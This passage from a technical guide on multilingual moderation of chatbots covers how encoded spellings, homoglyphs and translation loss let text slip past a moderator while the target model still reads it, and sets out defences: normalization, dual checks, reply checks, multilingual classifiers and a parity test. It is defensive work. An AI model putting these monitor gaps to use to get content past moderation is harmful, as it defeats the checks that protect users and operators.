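The method separated ordinary text from encoded text much less well in Chinese and Arabic because ordinary text in these languages tends to have few characters per token. Most Chinese words have only one or two characters, so even a tokenizer with a separate token for every word would usually average less than the threshold of 2.69 characters per token. In Inoue and colleagues' collection, GPT-4o's tokenizer used 2.4 tokens per Arabic word without vowel marks. Those words would have to average about seven characters (2.4 × 2.92), including the space between words, to reach the GPT-4o threshold, and Arabic words are usually shorter. An English threshold could therefore flag a large share of ordinary messages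 in both languages.

As a remedy, the researchers add GPT-2's tokenizer, which developers trained mainly on English. It splits many Chinese and Arabic letters into fragments of bytes. Decoding each fragment separately produces at least one character, so the total length of the decoded fragments exceeds the length of the message:

(total length of the separately decoded tokens) ÷ (length of the message) > 1

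If the ratio is above 1, the message is probably non-Latin, and the program can exempt it from the English threshold. This avoids the false alarms but leaves those messages unchecked, and the researchers did not test encoded text in these scripts. A builder could use samples of ordinary writing to set a separate threshold for each language that flags, say, the lowest 1%. The samples would need to include informal messages and names as well as edited text, or the real false-alarm rate would be higher.

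The check should run on the canonical text. In a small invented vocabulary, the earlier example "Quiero galletas ﬁnas ＳＩＮ maní" took 20 tokens for 30 code points, or 1.5 characters per token, which is below all four thresholds. After normalization it took five tokens, or six characters each. Checking the raw text would flag a harmless request that the program could have repaired.

### Checking the original as well as the translation

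A moderator that reads both the original and the English translation has two chances to detect a word. If the translator drops *maní*, the moderator may still find it in the Spanish. The moderator must be able to classify text in the user's language, so an English-only one like X-Guard's gains little.

A builder would normally block or flag a message if either check labels it unsafe. The number of extra false flags depends on how often both checks wrongly flag the same safe messages. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of unsafe ones on average across seven test sets, according to its developers. If the check on the translation had the same error rates, the pair would wrongly flag between 4.3% and 8.6% of safe prompts and miss between 0% and 9.5% of unsafe ones. A second check helps most when the two miss different unsafe messages, so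 two classifiers that are weak in the same languages would add processing without much protection.

A moderator that reads the original text can still process different text from the target model, for example if its front end strips accents. Unusual token splits can also affect the moderator and the translator but not the target model.

Another approach is to compare the raw message with the cleaned one, most simply by recording which characters the cleaning changed. An accent stored as a separate character needs no action, but a dozen deleted characters inside one word might justify a closer look. This comparison is exact and takes little compute. However, if the cleaning rules are too broad, it will flag almost every carefully spelled Persian message.

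A builder can also translate both the raw and cleaned versions and compare the translations or verdicts. If the raw version produces "Does the cake have any?" and the cleaned version produces "Does the cake have peanuts?", the stray characters changed the meaning, which a count of characters can't show. This check roughly doubles the amount of translation, and two translations can differ in wording but mean the same thing.

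Neither comparison finds a character that the cleaning program doesn't change, because the raw and cleaned versions are then identical. The comparison of translations also fails if the translator's front end deletes the same characters as the cleaning program, because the two translations will match even though the raw message contains something that the target model could read. The target model should therefore receive the canonical text even when the comparison finds nothing unusual.

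### Checking the model's reply

A moderator can also check the target model's replies. If the model recovers a word that the translator lost, the word may appear in the reply in ordinary spelling. For example, the chatbot might answer "Yes, our chocolate cake contains peanuts", and a check on the reply would find the mention that the input check missed. This catches content whether an encoding difference, a mistranslation or an ordinary classifier error let it through.

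Short replies are harder to check. A reply such as "Sí, lleva" ("Yes, it does") doesn't mention peanuts, so the moderator also needs the question. If it reads the question through the same translator, the original mismatch returns. An English moderator must also rely on a translation of the reply. The reply may contain unusual characters, especially if the model quotes the user, so the builder should clean it with the same program before checking it.

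Checking replies may make the user wait until the moderator has read the whole reply, or a long enough part of it. The check may also come too late if the model can use tools. A chatbot that places an order before it writes its answer needs a check on the action too. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives a similar reason for checking prompts first, since a harmful prompt to a tool-using system may trigger actions as well as text. That release classifies only prompts, so a builder who uses it needs another classifier for replies.

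### Classifiers that need no translator

A multilingual classifier reads the user's language directly, which removes the translator's mistakes and its front end. But the classifier has its own front end, *c*, so the moderator computes C(c(n(x))) while the target model still computes M(b(n(x))). The two may still read the text differently, though the difference may be smaller than with a translator if their tokenizers are similar.

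Accuracy still varies between languages. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe *LionGuard 2*, a classifier that Singapore's government uses to check both prompts and replies. An OpenAI model converts each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, which a small network trained by the researchers then classifies. On a local test set, LionGuard 2 reached an F1 score of 88.1 for Singlish, the Singaporean form of English that mixes in words from other languages. It scored between 78 and 88 for Chinese and Malay, but only 66.6 for Tamil. Google's Model Armor scored 73.4 for Tamil, and OpenAI's moderation service scored 7.4. A builder with Tamil-speaking users might therefore still prefer a translator, if a test on Tamil messages shows that it translates well enough.

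When the researchers randomly changed capitals, punctuation and spelling in the Singlish texts, LionGuard 2's score fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while the OpenAI service's fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The changes did not include homoglyphs or invisible characters, so the result doesn't remove the need for cleaning.

A classifier that runs without a translator may still be trained on translated text. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trained their multilingual classifiers partly on machine translations in 23 languages. Tan and colleagues tried adding comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil, but removed them because they lowered scores. After a manual review, they suspected that the translations had lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong. The two projects used different translation models and tests, so translation quality may explain their different choices.

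Speed is a clear advantage. Stepanov and Smechov report a median time of under 30 milliseconds for a 1,024-token text, and under 10 milliseconds for their smallest model. A translator has to write a full translation before an English moderator can start. The time saved could be used for a second check on the reply.

A defence may also need maintenance. LionGuard 2 depends on a commercial embedding model, and its developers warn that an update to that model may require them to retrain and retest the classifier. Retraining takes less than two minutes, but testing every language properly takes longer.

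### A parity test on harmless text

A parity test checks whether the translator's path and the target model's path recover the same content from equivalent spellings. The test can use harmless questions, such as ordinary ones about cakes, because it only checks whether both components can read the words.

For each language, fluent speakers write short sentences that each contain one important word. They then prepare two kinds of variant:

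- Equivalent spellings, which every component should understand in the same way. Examples are *maní* with four or five code points, Persian "I want" with a non-joiner or a space, and a full-width *ＳＩＮ* beside an ordinary *SIN*.
- Contrasting words, which the pipeline should keep apart. Examples are Spanish *llamó* and *llamo*, Hindi *kelā* ("banana") and *kalā* ("art"), and the quantities 2¼ and 21/4.

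Without the contrasting words, a program that stripped every accent would do very well. The speakers should also include messages as people type them, with missing marks, emoji and text pasted from web pages.

The builder sends every variant through the programs the service runs, since these may differ from the tokenizer's published file. Comparing the results at each stage shows where a difference begins.

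| Stage | What to compare | A good result for equivalent spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | The code points of the canonical text | Identical, or different only where the rules allow it |
| Each front end's normalizer | The text it passes to the tokenizer | No letters or meaningful marks lost |
| Tokens | Unknown tokens, and the text rebuilt from the tokens | No unknown tokens and no missing letters |
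| Translation | Whether the English contains the important word | The word appears every time |
| Moderation | The verdict under a harmless test rule, such as "flag peanuts" | The same correct verdict |
| Target model | Its answer when asked which ingredient the customer mentioned | The correct ingredient |

Two tokenizers will nearly always produce different numbers, so different tokens alone are not a failure. The last three stages show whether the difference affects how the networks interpret the text. The builder should ask the target model about the ingredient in a separate test conversation, so that the question doesn't reveal the answer.

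Suppose the builder tests 200 Hindi variants and records whether the translation kept the important word and whether the target model understood it.

| | Target model understood it | Target model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Translation kept it | 168 | 6 |
| Translation lost it | 14 | 12 |

The disagreement rate is the share of variants that only one path understood:

(14 + 6) ÷ 200 = 10%

In the 14 cases, or 7%, the moderator could miss something that the target model reads. In the other six disagreements, the moderator could flag a message that the target model didn't understand. The 12 variants that neither path understood don't count as disagreements, but a high number of them would mean the service fails its Hindi-speaking users.

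The builder should also run each sentence in its ordinary spelling. If the translator still loses the word in four of the 14 sentences, those four are mistranslations, and better cleaning won't fix them. The other ten losses probably come from the encoding or the token splits.

Disagreement rates should be calculated separately for each language. If 10 of 1,000 Spanish variants and 15 of 50 Persian variants produce disagreements, the combined rate is only 2.4%, although the Persian rate is 30%. A small sample can also miss disagreements. If 300 variants produce none, the true rate for similar text could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

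The builder has to repeat the test after every change to the cleaning rules, the Unicode library, a tokenizer, the program that runs a model, or any of the models. The first three stages normally give the same output every time, so a computer can compare their output with saved results within seconds and stop an update if anything has changed. The later stages can vary from run to run, so the builder needs to run them several times and set a limit on how much the disagreement rate may rise.

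The provider of an online translator may update it without telling customers, so testing it on a regular schedule is safer than waiting for an announcement. Each round of tests should also include some new sentences, because if developers keep adjusting the rules to the same saved examples, the score can improve while ordinary messages still fail.
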